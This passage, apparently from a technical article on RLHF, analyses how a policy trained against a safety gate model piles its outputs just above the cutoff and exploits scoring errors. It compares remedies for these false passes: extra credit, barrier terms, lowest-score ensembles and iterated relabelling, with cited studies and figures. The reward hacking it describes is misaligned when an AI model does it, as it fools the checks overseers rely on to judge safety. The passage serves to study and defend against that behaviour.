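The more direct way to remove a pile is to keep rewarding higher gate scores above the cutoff. Suppose each unit of score above 0.6 adds b to the reward. In the running example, each unit also lowers the gated reward by 1, so the net change is b − 1. If b is less than 1, lower passing scores still earn more total reward, so the pile stays but gets wider. If b equals 1, outputs above the cutoff spread out as they did under the reference policy. If b is greater than 1, they move towards the top of the scale.

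The table shows results from the formula for the best policy at four values of b, with β = 0.05, a uniform reference and random scoring errors of 0.05.

| Extra credit, b | Outputs within 0.1 of the cutoff | Average gated reward | False passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 0.35 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 0.31 | 15% |
| 1 | 25% | 0.20 | 5% |
| 1.5 | 3% | 0.09 | 0.5% |

Extra credit reduces false passes, but it lowers the average gated reward more than a stricter training cutoff does. A training cutoff of 0.7 with no extra credit brings false passes down to 0.6% and keeps an average gated reward of 0.25. Extra credit needs b = 1.5 to reduce false passes as much, and leaves an average gated reward of only 0.09. The stricter cutoff loses less reward because it removes just the outputs that are likely to fail, while extra credit also rewards outputs that were already safe for becoming safer. Extra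 credit is worth the lost reward only if the designer values that additional safety.

The size of the extra credit, b, is also hard to set. The gated reward lost for each unit of added score differs between prompts, so a value of b that barely spreads out the scores clustered just above the cutoff on risky requests can push scores on mildly sensitive requests to the top of the scale. Extra credit also restores the incentive, which the gate had removed, to keep gaming the score after an output has passed.

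A barrier gives extra credit for scoring further above the cutoff, with each further gain in score adding less. A common form adds η · log(s − τ) to the reward, a term that falls without limit as the score approaches the cutoff. In the one-output example, the best score becomes 0.6 + η, so η = 0.05 puts it at 0.65. With the KL penalty, the average gated reward falls to 0.30, the same as with a training cutoff of 0.65. But 10% of passes are false, compared with 6% under the stricter cutoff, because the barrier makes outputs just above 0.6 less common without excluding them.

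Barriers are useful when a policy must not cross the limit even during training. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses one to keep every policy that training produces within several harmlessness limits, provided that the initial policy is within them. The method uses human judgements to estimate the distance to each limit, then applies a cautious lower bound on that distance, so the barrier pushes harder when the estimate is uncertain.

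### Pessimistic gate scores

A fixed margin is the same for every output, even though a gate model's uncertainty may be much higher for some outputs than others. An alternative is to train several gate models and require the lowest score to reach the cutoff. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence for this approach, although its rewards had no gate.

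Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. A much larger "gold" model supplied the preference labels, and in the more realistic runs they deliberately reversed 25% of them. They then tested three ways of combining the scores:

- the average;
- the lowest score;
- the average minus a penalty for disagreement, λ times the variance of the five scores.

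Picking the best of up to 12,500 responses to each prompt caused no over-optimisation when the reward models' scores were combined by taking the lowest score or by penalising disagreement. Averaging the scores did cause over-optimisation when the labels were noisy, because one model that scores a response far too high can still pull the average up. With reinforcement learning, taking the lowest score and penalising disagreement both reduced over-optimisation, but preventing it also required a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

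Gating on the lowest of five scores has the effect of adding a margin that widens when the models disagree. If their errors are independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, the lowest score is on average 0.058 below the true quality. An output exactly at the standard passes only 3% of the time. Good outputs also fail more often. One with a true quality of 0.65 passes 42% of the time, compared with 84% under a single model. Outputs then pile up where the lowest score just clears the cutoff, at a higher true quality than before.

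The protection from taking the lowest score depends on the models making different mistakes. If a trick fools each model 20% of the time independently, it fools all five about once in 3,000 attempts. If the models learned the same mistake from the same data, it may fool all five 20% of the time, and taking the lowest score hardly helps. Coste and colleagues' five models shared their training data and pretrained starting point, so they gave less protection against shared mistakes than five unrelated models would. Running five gate models on every output also takes more compute, although Coste and colleagues found little improvement beyond four or five.

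### Relabelling and retraining

The remedies so far work around the gate model's errors. Reducing the errors instead protects against false passes without giving up gated reward. In the running example, halving the scoring error lowers false passes from 24% to 15% when errors are random, and from 54% to 25% when the policy exploits them. But the policy's outputs change during training, so one set of labels isn't enough.

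Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated relabelling. In each of four rounds, they sampled pairs of responses from the latest policy, had a gold model choose the better one, retrained the reward model and then trained the policy again. The gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores narrowed from round to round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved far from its starting point, but by the fourth it stayed positive at similar distances.

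The gains shrank after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four in every version of the method. Two choices mattered most. Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the newest ones or a fixed-size sample, though it takes more compute with each round. Restarting the policy from the original model each time was the most reliable option, because a policy that had already learned to exploit the reward model was hard to repair, even with a better reward model.

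Wolf and colleagues labelled responses to a broad set of instructions, in a setup that had no cutoff. For a gate, more of the labels should go to outputs near the cutoff, with a few still going to the highest-scoring ones. Once outputs have piled up at the cutoff, even a random sample would contain many near it.

A developer also has to check the cutoff after each round. Retraining can shift the gate model's scale, so a score of 0.6 may not mean what it did before. A new pile will form just above the cutoff and start to include outputs that the new model scores wrongly, so a single round of relabelling is unlikely to be enough.
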